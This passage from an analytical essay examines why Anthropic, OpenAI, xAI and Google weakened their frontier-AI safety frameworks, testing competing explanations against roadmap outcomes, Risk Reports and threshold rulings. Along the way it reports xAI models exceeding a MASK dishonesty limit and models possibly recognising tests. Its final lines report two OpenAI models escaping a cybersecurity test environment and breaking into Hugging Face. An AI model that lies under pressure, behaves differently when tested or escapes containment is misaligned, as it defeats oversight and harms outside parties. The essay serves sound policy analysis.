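Their list omits a fourth option, publishing the Roadmap and Risk Reports while keeping the promise to pause. Karnofsky rejects it because staff would again have had two incompatible plans. That is a serious objection to combining the Roadmap with the old safeguards. He concedes that the Risk Reports conflict less with the old policy, though he thinks the threat of a pause would have distorted them. Anthropic could therefore have offered much of what persuaded Williams and Freund without giving up the pause.

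A fixed threshold also had an advantage that the new design lacks. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without clear tripwires, the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off alarms. Anthropic must now judge for itself when the danger warrants alarm. In a second post on the policy, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one.

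### How much of this is a separate explanation

Bad design adds little to competitive pressure as an explanation for why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Without competitors, Anthropic could have paused until its security was strong enough, which would have been slow but achievable. Karnofsky's other complaint, that the company could not tell when a model had crossed a capability threshold, repeats the argument about weak tests.

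If Karnofsky is right about how organisations work, staff will do more with targets based on what they can achieve than with targets based on acceptable risk, even with perfect tests and no competitors. This helps explain why Anthropic replaced its undefined higher safety levels with a list of dated goals.

Bad design also explains part of the earlier change to the test link. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in October 2024, it found that it had not always followed the letter of its rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late, after using the time to improve them. It had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy with ones it considered stronger, without updating the policy. It had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, its tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer, because it could not confidently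 predict the buffer. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexibility. Only the buffer lapse shows that its methods were too weak. The deadline and the list of autonomy tests were badly designed whatever competitors were doing, because the company broke those rules in order to run better tests.

Karnofsky's claim about motivation rests mostly on his own account of what he saw at Anthropic, but it can be checked. If he is right, Anthropic should meet its roadmap goals roughly on time. It should also publish unwelcome findings in its Risk Reports, because such findings no longer oblige it to stop.

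### The roadmap since February

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) and the roadmap's update log record what happened to each goal that Anthropic had closed by 19 October.

| Goal | Target | Outcome, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met; two under way by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on keeping customer data for safety purposes | 1 April | Met on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
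| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July | Declared met on 8 July |
| List the components of a highly secure research environment and estimate its costs | 15 May, later moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that links a model's output to a specific set of weights | 30 September | Met |
| Check training data and models against the published principles for Claude's behaviour | 1 October | Retired on 19 October, partly unmet |
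| Find flaws in its weapons classifiers at least as well as all bug bounty participants together | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |

Anthropic counts six of the seven as met, but some were easy. The first two required it only to choose projects and write a report, and it had said it was highly confident of doing both. It postponed the date for the secure research environment by four and a half months so that staff could work on broader security improvements first.

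The red-teaming goal is much better evidence, because Anthropic had been less sure of success and had said in advance how it would judge the result. Its automated system attacked three generations of classifiers with eight questions from the bug bounty. It matched the best human submission in one of the 24 combinations and beat it in the other 23. It took one to two days, while the bounties ran for weeks or months. Anthropic judged the results itself and has not yet published the details. The goal also covered chemical weapons, but the comparison used only biological classifiers.

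The retired goal mattered most for the risk that models pursue aims of their own. Anthropic had kept its published principles up to date and reported on its models' behaviour, but it admitted that it had tested its safety arguments less extensively than it intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That was a sensible reason to stop, but Anthropic did not replace the goal, so by 19 October the roadmap had no dated goal for alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. Version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case on this risk once a model crossed the lower AI research threshold, whereas the roadmap let it retire the goal with a note in the log.

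### The Risk Reports since February

Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February, rated the catastrophic risk from automated AI research as very low. Outside reviewers wrote in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that they would probably have disagreed with that rating on the report's evidence alone, though more evidence had appeared since. They had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, but wanted larger and more detailed surveys of how its staff used the models.

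Later reports contain more unwelcome findings. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and wrote that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary aimed at cybersecurity readers, the company then raised its rating for misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. Karnofsky counts classifiers against these weapons as the old policy's partial success, so a company protecting its reputation had good reason to keep quiet about the gap.

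In its August report, Anthropic argued that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have escaped notice. If such misalignment did exist, the company claimed only that its defences were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It listed reasons it might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of these reports but added, "It turns out I was wrong". He found some of the new information rather alarming and noted that Anthropic did not have to disclose it. His approval assumes that the company did not leave out the worst information.

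This record fits Karnofsky's prediction, but it is only a mild test. None of the August ratings rose above "low", so Anthropic has not yet had to publish that one of its models posed a high risk and explain why it went ahead. It had also admitted awkward facts under the old policy, including its lapses in 2024. Mowshowitz notes that it filed a prospectus for its share sale in October 2026, which gave it another reason to be candid.

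In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. These reviews could show whether the company is leaving things out, but they start from the subjects it has chosen to cover. The August report has no separate chapter on cyberattacks because Anthropic's policy does not list them among its main threats, yet according to the same commentary, they drove more of the report's changes than anything else.

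## What each explanation predicts, and the order in which events happened

Anthropic's record since February fits Karnofsky's explanation of bad design, but it fits other explanations too. A company that dropped its pause commitment to protect its revenue could also publish candid reports, once those reports no longer obliged it to stop. Evidence can distinguish between explanations only where they predict different things, so the table lists what we would expect to see if each one were the main cause.

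| What to look at | Weak tests | Competition and cost | Avoiding legal duties | Bad design | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When developers change their rules | After tests give unclear results | As a costly threshold comes close | When a law that would enforce the rules is in sight | After staff have struggled to follow the rules | Yes |
| Which part they loosen | The test link, and definitions that nobody can measure | The consequence link | Firm promises of any kind, in documents the law covers | Whatever proved unworkable | Yes |
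| Which companies change | All that test highly capable models | Those with strict promises and the most to lose by stopping | All that the law covers, at about the same time | Those with the most detailed rules | Partly |
| Which way unclear cases go | Towards precaution or more testing | Towards release, above all where safeguards are expensive | Towards whatever the wording allows | Towards precaution where staff can build the safeguards | Partly |
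| Whether judgment replaces fixed limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| What developers say in public | They have learned and need flexibility | The same | The same | The same | No |

Commentators often argue from the last two rows, where all four explanations predict the same thing. When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, the critic Gary Marcus concluded that "competitive pressure—not safety" governs the company's decisions, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). A company with poor tests or clumsy rules would also have replaced fixed limits with judgment, so that change alone doesn't support him. The new clause on competitors is better evidence for his view, because the other explanations give OpenAI little reason to add it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) isn't decisive either, because it credits the changes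 to the company's testing, outside experts and "lessons from the field", as almost any company would.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI announces that it is revising its framework; Karnofsky begins pushing for a new RSP |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI publishes the rewritten framework |
| May 2025 | Anthropic republishes its pause commitment in version 2.2, then activates ASL-3 |
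| June 2025 | The large laboratory trial begins |
| July 2025 | OpenAI first treats a model as High in biology, as a precaution |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 19 December 2025 | Anthropic publishes its FCF |
| 18 February 2026 | Hong and colleagues publish the trial |
| 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy takes effect |

Karnofsky began pushing for the revision seven months before Newsom signed SB 53 and four months before the trial started, so neither event can have prompted him. Either could still have influenced the text that Anthropic published a year later.

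OpenAI was also working on changes to its thresholds by then. Its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), dated 7 February, restates the old limits on releasing and developing models in the same section where OpenAI promises "refinements to our risk thresholds".

When OpenAI published the new version in April, its tests were still producing clear results. OpenAI wrote that, even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It did not make its first precautionary designation in biology until July. Unclear results therefore cannot have forced the April rewrite, though OpenAI may have expected them, since it also wrote that its systems would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm.

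Both companies rewrote their rules shortly before they expected the rules to constrain them. Anthropic says it chose to restructure its policy "*before* we reach these higher levels". Karnofsky called the change urgent, partly because he thought the last chance to make it could come relatively soon. OpenAI changed the requirements for High models, which it expected soon, but still promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework again, now that its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

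This pattern fits the cost explanation, though people who sincerely thought a rule was bad would also want to fix it before it applied. Two other details from spring 2025 point towards competition. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the rewrite came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. OpenAI also said it was relying more on automated tests partly so that it could release models faster.

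The order of events supports the bad-design account less than Karnofsky's essay suggests. His main example of a goal that worked is the ASL-3 classifiers, which Anthropic activated three months after he began pushing for change. He had been advising on the policy since about autumn 2024, so he had seen some of the difficulties before he began pushing, but part of the experience he cites came later.

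### Earlier bills, drafts and tests

Developers had reason to expect legislation even before SB 53. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required them to have safety protocols and a way to shut a model down before they began training it, and to undergo annual independent audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy about two weeks after the veto, so it probably drafted much of the text while the bill could still have become law. That makes legal caution a more plausible reason for loosening the link to tests in 2024 than the publication date suggests. But Anthropic kept the pause commitment in that version, and a company worried about enforceable promises would have had more reason to remove that commitment than its rules on testing.

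New York's RAISE Act gave developers less reason to keep their frameworks vague. The version awaiting the governor's decision in autumn 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", regardless of what developers had committed to in their frameworks, so vague wording would have given them little protection. Penalties would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

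Drafts of the European Code of Practice were circulating before OpenAI's April rewrite. Goldman and Kahn report that the latest draft had made testing for disinformation risks voluntary instead of mandatory, and that some members of the European Parliament objected. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework that same spring. It may have followed the draft, or the drafters may have followed industry. A researcher unconnected with OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release, another possible reason that would have applied equally to OpenAI and the drafters.

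Nobody can rule out that a general expectation of regulation influenced both companies in early 2025. The case for legal avoidance is stronger for how they organised their documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the duties under California's law and the EU's AI Act separately from the Preparedness Framework, much as Anthropic's FCF does. But *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their frameworks, reports that Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits out of the voluntary policy and into the FCF when it wrote version 3.0. This exposed the commitments to penalties, the opposite of what one would expect from legal avoidance.

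Earlier test results also weaken the argument from timing. Anthropic did not need the large trial to learn that its tests were poor, since it had already found a weakness in its methods in its own October 2024 review. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on laboratory studies as rare and mostly tiny or short. Anthropic may also have known the trial's results well before February 2026, because it co-sponsored the work and the laboratory phase had ended months earlier. So weak tests may have been part of Karnofsky's case from the beginning. The dates do rule out that he was reacting to the trial or to Anthropic's first precautionary designation.

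### Developers in different positions

Weak tests and new laws affected many developers at once. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. The companies' revisions should look alike if these shared conditions were the main cause, but if competition was, they should differ with what each company had promised and what it stood to lose.

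Zhu traced individual commitments from one version of a framework to the next and judged whether each had become weaker or stronger. The "weakened" column below includes commitments that a developer dropped or moved to another document or a list of recommendations. The percentages exclude new commitments.

| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | New | Share weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 82% |
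| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 94% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 93% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 71% |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 38% |
| Meta, 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 46% |
| Microsoft, 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 69% |
| xAI, four revisions, 2025 to 2026 | 43 | 23 | 22 | 65% |

OpenAI's rewrite and Anthropic's version 3.0 together weakened 86 of the 92 commitments they changed, or 93%. The other four companies weakened 86 of 143, or 60%. OpenAI and Anthropic make most of their money by selling their own models and had made the strictest promises about stopping. Google, Meta and Microsoft have other large businesses. This difference is roughly what the competition account predicts.

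Another explanation for the difference is that a company can only weaken a promise it has made, and Google DeepMind had never promised much more than a response plan. The bad-design account also predicts the most changes where the rules were most detailed. Companies can respond to competition by reading a rule narrowly and leaving its text alone, as xAI did when it released a coding model that exceeded the company's own limit on lying. Zhu's counts don't capture this kind of response, so the competition account could still fit xAI, even though it was chasing the leaders and weakened a smaller share of its commitments than they did.

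The counts give little support to the legal explanation. Among all the revisions Zhu traced, those published before SB 53 took effect weakened 78% of the commitments they changed, and those published afterwards weakened 72%. Meta added 57 commitments in 2026, possibly because the law requires a framework to cover ten subjects.

The companies also responded differently to the same difficulties of measurement, so weak tests were not enough to make every developer abandon numbers. Google DeepMind's threshold for automated AI research once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration, but the company removed the figure and now refers only to "historical rates". OpenAI added a figure in April 2025, defining its Critical threshold partly as a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Amazon,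 which does not depend on selling its own models, applied criteria it had fixed in advance, though these were easy to follow because an unclear result counted as no uplift.

Zhu's figures warrant some caution. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding, one person settled the disputes, and no second person checked the results independently. The figures also weight every commitment equally, so losing the pause commitment counts no more than changing a minor procedure.

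### Several causes at once

Only a handful of companies have revised their frameworks, and they borrow from one another. OpenAI wrote that its new Capabilities Reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped inform its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. When two companies loosen their rules, the second may be imitating the first, so the similarity is weaker evidence of a common cause than it would be if they had decided independently.

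Published documents are also a late and partial record of what companies decide. Anthropic republished its policy twice in spring 2025 with the pause commitment intact, while Karnofsky was already arguing inside the company for removing that commitment. Stelling, Murray and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), found that xAI had introduced discretionary language in several places where an earlier version of its framework used "would". They caution that a company may simplify its public text while strengthening its internal practice, or the reverse. The people who explain the changes also have an interest in how others see those changes, and they don't always agree. Anthropic and Karnofsky, for example, disagreed over whether politics prompted version 3.0.

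Anthropic blamed a combination of causes, and it is hard to say how much each contributed, as an example with invented numbers shows. Under the old policy, an unclear test result counted as crossing the threshold, so poor tests made a pause more likely. Suppose the chance of a pause within two years was 20% with good tests and 80% with poor ones, and that a pause would do the company 2 units of harm if its rivals were far behind and 10 if they were close.

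| | Rivals far behind | Rivals close |
|---|---|---|
| Good tests | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Poor tests | 1.6 | 8.0 |

The expected cost of keeping the promise rises from 0.4 to 8, an increase of 7.6. Poor tests alone would add 1.2 and close rivals alone would add 1.6. The other 4.8 appears only when both are present, so neither accounts for it alone. Competition's share of the decision could reasonably be put anywhere from about a fifth to more than four-fifths, depending on how much of the joint 4.8 is attributed to it.

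## How developers ruled when results were unclear and when they were clear

It is impossible to calculate how much competition mattered, but individual release decisions give some clues. If weak tests were the main reason developers moved away from fixed thresholds, they should have treated unclear results similarly whether the required safeguards were cheap or ruinously expensive. They should also have kept their commitments when results were clear.

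### Precaution at the affordable thresholds

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, although it had not decided that the model needed it. Its trial of written attack plans had been inconclusive, and its quick biology tests could no longer rule out danger. Jared Kaplan sounded more worried than Anthropic did in its official statement. According to Lovely's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), he told TIME that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

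Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but had warned that the next models might, so it began work on the protections early, as it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). By the time it released Opus 4, it had more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, and classifiers that added only "moderate compute overhead". Anthropic had therefore already done much of the work when it decided to apply ASL-3 protections to Opus 4. It could also reverse the decision, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

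OpenAI made a similar ruling two months later about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" of this but would treat the model as High anyway. Its evidence was mixed.

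| Evidence | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| 350 questions on fixing virology experiments | No better than earlier models, all of which beat the human average of 40% |
| 108 questions on faulty laboratory protocols | The highest score so far, but below the 42% median of 19 scientists with doctorates |
| Questions on practical know-how that is rarely written down | Above the 63% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile, below the 80% that experts reached by consensus |
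| Ten hard questions that depend on searching the literature, chosen by the biosecurity group SecureBio | Four right, against an average of 1.5 for o3, an earlier OpenAI model |
| Seven outside experts, who each used the model for three to five hours | An average success rating of about 7.7 out of 10, with the greatest benefit for people who already had laboratory experience |

The seven experts thought beginners would still need practical skills and judgment. They also found wrong details in the model's answers that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. On these results alone, OpenAI could have argued the model was below the threshold.

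OpenAI decided otherwise because its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High. Each new model was only slightly better than the last, but OpenAI believed that a series of small improvements could add up to High capability. This is a sensible way to treat gradual progress, because a company that asks only whether each model is much more dangerous than its predecessor may never act.

OpenAI also had safeguards ready. It had worked on biological safeguards for more than a year, and it used two layers of automated monitoring on everything users did with the agent. In *Risky Business*, analysts at NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, praised the company for acting without definitive evidence of risk. A critic who reviewed the system card in a blog post, *ChatGPT Agent*, objected that OpenAI had not said whether it had the security controls that its framework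 requires at High, and thought the standard was too vague for outsiders to check such a claim. If so, the rating may have been less of a burden on OpenAI than it appeared.

### Rule-outs at the next thresholds

When Anthropic announced that it had activated ASL-3, it also said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed anything stronger. Lovely objected that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3, and had not done so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and the company later pointed out that its current policy did define the abilities that would require ASL-4. That definition is enough to make the rule-out meaningful, because Anthropic was judging the model's abilities, not its own safeguards. But Anthropic had also dropped its promise to write the warning tests in advance, so outsiders had no fixed standard for checking how far below the threshold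 Opus 4 was.

OpenAI's July decision followed the same pattern. Experts from Signature Science, a national security firm, tested whether ChatGPT agent could help design new biological threats. They rated none of their sessions Critical, the level above High.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it continued to rule out that its models had reached the next thresholds, for help to state weapons programmes and for automated AI research. For weapons, it relied largely on testing with experts, who still found serious errors in the models' help. For research, where the models had become too capable for most of the automated tests, it relied largely on asking its own staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

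A survey of staff is reasonable evidence, because people who use a model every day know a lot about where it fails. However, it measures opinion, and the respondents work for the company that would face the consequences of a "yes".

Anthropic later claimed that it took the precaution whenever it was unsure. That is true of ASL-3, but true of the next thresholds only if Anthropic had no serious doubt about Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

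### How cost can change a ruling

A small model shows why cost might matter. Suppose that a developer declares a crossing when

p × H > C

Suppose p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, H is the harm the developer thinks declaring this would prevent, and C is the loss that declaring would cause. The developer declares when p × H is greater than C, so the cut-off for p is C ÷ H. If H is 10 and declaring requires safeguards that cause a loss of 1, the cut-off is 0.1. If declaring instead requires a pause that causes a loss of 8, the cut-off is 0.8.

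| Probability that the model has crossed | Ruling if declaring costs 1 | Ruling if declaring costs 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| 0.5 | Crossed | Not crossed |
| 0.9 | Crossed | Crossed |

At a probability of 0.5, the developer makes opposite rulings on equally strong evidence. This does not show bad faith, because a company protecting its revenue and a company afraid of handing the lead to a careless rival could both put the loss from a pause at 8 and rule the same way. The company worried about a rival might be even more reluctant to pause, because it may think that pausing alone prevents little harm. If it lowers H, the harm a pause would prevent, from 10 to 5, the cut-off for a pause becomes 1.6. Since no probability can exceed 1, it would never declare the threshold crossed, however strong the evidence.

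But Anthropic had promised not to decide in this way. Its precautionary default amounted to using one low cut-off, perhaps 0.05, for every threshold. A developer with that rule would declare a threshold crossed at a probability of 0.5 in both columns. If it weighed the consequences instead, it would break its own published rule, even if it had good reasons.

The rulings on Opus 4.5 and 4.6 do not show whether Anthropic did this, because a higher threshold is also less likely to have been reached. If a bathroom scale accurate to within five kilos reads 71, it cannot show whether someone weighs more than 70 kilos, but it can show that they weigh less than 100. Similarly, Anthropic could have been unsure about the lower weapons threshold and rightly confident about the higher one. The table's first row would then describe the higher threshold, and cost would have made no difference.

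Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic is a reason to suspect that the burden of crossing a threshold influenced rulings. OpenAI's ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 is another, because it gave the model the precautionary rating in cybersecurity but not in long-range autonomy, where the rating would have required further safeguards. Burden explains the ruling on the research threshold less well, because Anthropic already had the ASL-3 security that a crossing would have required. Writing the affirmative case would have been hard work, but it would not have required a pause. Burden is therefore a better explanation for caution failing at the higher weapons threshold, if caution did fail there, than at the research threshold.

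The ruling on Sonnet 3.7 is ambiguous for a similar reason. When Anthropic found that this model did not need ASL-3, it had not finished building the protections. A few months later, with the protections finished, it applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution. Having them ready made ASL-3 easier to declare, but Opus 4 was also the more capable model.

If cost does influence these rulings, developers can make themselves more cautious by building safeguards early. In the example, a company that spends in advance to cut the remaining cost of declaring from 8 to 1 will declare at a probability of 0.1 instead of waiting for 0.8. Anthropic and OpenAI both did something like this for biological weapons in 2025, though Karnofsky saw no way to do the same for protection against state-backed thieves.

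### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's limit was much simpler to apply. In its *Risk Management Framework*, xAI (2025) required "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

MASK is a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. The tester puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie about a fact, then asks about that fact neutrally and compares the answers. The AI Lab Watch post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* gives an example in which the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model has lied if it says yes in that role and no when asked neutrally.

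xAI defended releasing its coding model, which had a rate of 71.9%, in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025). The company said the result did "not currently pose serious concerns" because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It also judged the overall risk low because the model was weaker than Grok 4, its main model, at tasks that could help with weapons or hacking. It suggested that the rate might have been high because safety training had taught the model to answer every question that did not show clear criminal intent.

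xAI's own description of the model weakens this defence. Earlier in the card, it wrote that people could use Grok Code Fast 1 "as a general-purpose chat model", and it gave this as the reason for running the same tests as on Grok 4. xAI did not claim that nobody would use the model that way, only that few people would. The critic pointed out that the limit contained no exception for a model's purpose or its abilities.

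Weak measurement does not excuse xAI's decision. MASK contains 1,000 questions, so chance could move a score by a few points, but not from 50% to 71.9%. There is a good argument that the test is a poor measure of danger. The critic thinks it measures willingness to lie on request, which has almost nothing to do with whether a model secretly pursues its own goals, and suspects that models may recognise the test. If xAI had agreed, it could have withdrawn the limit and explained why. Instead, it kept the test and the limit, and decided after seeing the score that the limit did not matter for this model.

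In the earlier example, a clear result makes the probability of a crossing 1, so a developer that counts a harm of 10 and a cost of 8 would declare one. A developer that does not declare a crossing must think the harm is smaller than the cost, and xAI said as much when it called the result no serious concern. xAI may have been right about the harm, but it made a judgment at release that its fixed threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

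### What the 49% measures

In November 2025 xAI released Grok 4.1 in two versions, one of which, Grok 4.1 Thinking, reasons before it answers. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists a dishonesty rate of 0.49 for this version, which was within the limit. Gallagher mistakenly reports this as "an honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold". With an honesty rate of 49%, the model could have lied in as many as 51% of cases, which would have put it over the limit.

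xAI calculates the rate as the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. A rate of 49% does not mean that the model told the truth the other 51% of the time, because that remainder also includes evasions, refusals and questions on which it had no stable belief. The critic cites an older xAI model that lied on 63% of the questions and was honest on only 14%.

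| xAI model | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 46% | Yes |

The figures for Grok 4 Fast come from Microsoft's catalogue page, *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, not from xAI. If they are right, xAI exceeded its limit a second time, and its earlier reason would not apply because it had not built this model mainly for coding.

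With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on a score of 49% is about three points either way, so Grok 4.1 Thinking's true rate could be slightly above 50%. xAI's rule depends only on the score, so the model passed. Under Anthropic's old default, the same score would have been inconclusive. xAI also wrote that training for honesty had reduced the model's lying, but both versions of Grok 4.1 lied more often than Grok 4.

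xAI's framework contained one other number. The company would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. For Grok 4.1, it reported that its filter missed 3% of restricted biology requests, and 20% when the requests included text meant to trick it. The lower figure is within the limit and the higher one is four times as large as the limit allows. The framework did not specify which kind of request counted. Nor is either figure exactly an answer rate, because the model might still refuse a request that the filter had missed. Even a threshold with a number in it can leave much of the test link unwritten.

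Neither limit was legally binding in 2025. In December, two days before the duties in SB 53 began, xAI (2025) updated its framework to comply with the law and kept both limits, without adding an exception for coding models. This counts against the legal explanation, because a company that wanted above all to avoid enforceable promises would have dropped the numbers. The framework's introduction does leave xAI some room, since it refers to thresholds that the company "may utilize". If xAI now released a model that scored 71.9%, its lawyers would probably rely on those words, and the Attorney General would probably rely on the plainer sentence about deployment. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, reports a rate of 27%, although on a modified version of MASK.

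### Google's Deep Think update

Google's case concerned an earlier step, the duty to test. In its Frontier Safety Framework, as quoted by Gallagher, Google promised evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gemini 3 Pro had failed 68.9% of the abstract reasoning puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Deep Think, the reasoning mode that Google updated on 12 February 2026, failed only 15.4%. "Material" is a matter of judgment, but it is hard to see how a change of that size would not qualify.

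Google did not publish new risk evaluations with the update. It first told the Midas Project that the older ones still applied because Deep Think ran on the existing Gemini 3 Pro model, and it mentioned additional tests only later. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model since the update, so people had been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days. Her inference is plausible, but Google's first reply contradicts it and she has no direct proof.

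A high score on puzzles does not show that a model is dangerous, so Google did not ignore a capability threshold as xAI ignored its limit. Google may not have broken its promise either, because the words Gallagher quotes are about running evaluations, not publishing them. If Google ran the additional evaluations before the launch, it kept its promise. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did, and cost is a poor excuse for not publishing the results, because a company that has already run its tests can publish a summary for very little.

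## What developers did in 2026 when the costly thresholds came close

xAI and Google had little at stake in those cases beyond the timing of a launch. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI came close to thresholds at which they had once promised much more, including a halt to development. By then Anthropic had replaced most of its fixed responses with its own judgment, while OpenAI still had a written promise to stop.

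### Anthropic's ruling on Mythos 5

In June, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

Both statements can be true because the threshold no longer concerns uplift. Since the May revision, a model meets it only if it can stand in for a leading specialist, rather than just help. The team Anthropic has in mind has millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, and it would have to manage every step from design to deployment with the model in the specialist's place.

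As a hypothetical example, suppose such a project has four stages and the team has a 40% chance of getting through each. It would succeed about 2.6% of the time. If the model raised each chance to 60%, the team would succeed 13% of the time, five times as often. A leading specialist might raise each chance to 90%, and the overall success rate to 66%. The model makes this team far more dangerous but does not substitute for the specialist. In 2025, Anthropic had treated a fivefold uplift for amateurs as a significant added risk.

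Anthropic made that revision on 26 May, two weeks before it published the ruling. The old test of helping "significantly" is almost what Anthropic then wrote about Mythos 5, so the timing supports the suspicion that the company changed the threshold to clear the model. But the old threshold also required greater harm, and the phrase "significantly uplift" doesn't specify the scale of the damage, so Mythos 5 might not have crossed that threshold either. Anthropic said it made the change to "better track the threat model of concern".

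Crossing the threshold would also have had milder consequences than Anthropic once expected, because the company no longer planned ASL-4 protections and its commitments to delay do not cover weapons. It would have had to discuss in a Risk Report whether it met its own recommendations to the industry, which could have been embarrassing but would not have stopped any work. Fear of the consequences is therefore a weaker reason to doubt this ruling than to doubt the rulings on Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic made when crossing a threshold could still have meant a pause.

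### A delay that no threshold required

For cyberattacks, by contrast, Anthropic had no threshold, yet it held its Mythos models back for four months and let only selected partners use Claude Mythos Preview. In April, during this delay, Anthropic noted that it remained free to pause wherever it saw fit, which it was already doing.

Mowshowitz agrees that the steps Amodei lists in Anthropic's defence, including the Mythos delay, were costly. But he thinks legitimate outside considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them, sometimes in ways the public could not see. If the delay was one of those, it is weaker evidence of good judgment.

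Anthropic has since made the restriction part of how it sells its models. In November it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two variants of one underlying model. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), only vetted organisations can use the Mythos variant, through verification programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research. This costs the company much less than withholding a model, since it can sell the other variant to everyone else.

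Outsiders cannot hold a developer to an unwritten rule. Anthropic would not have broken any promise if it had released Mythos to everyone in March.

### The rule OpenAI had written for itself

In July, two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and rated High in cybersecurity. The other was a more capable, unreleased model.

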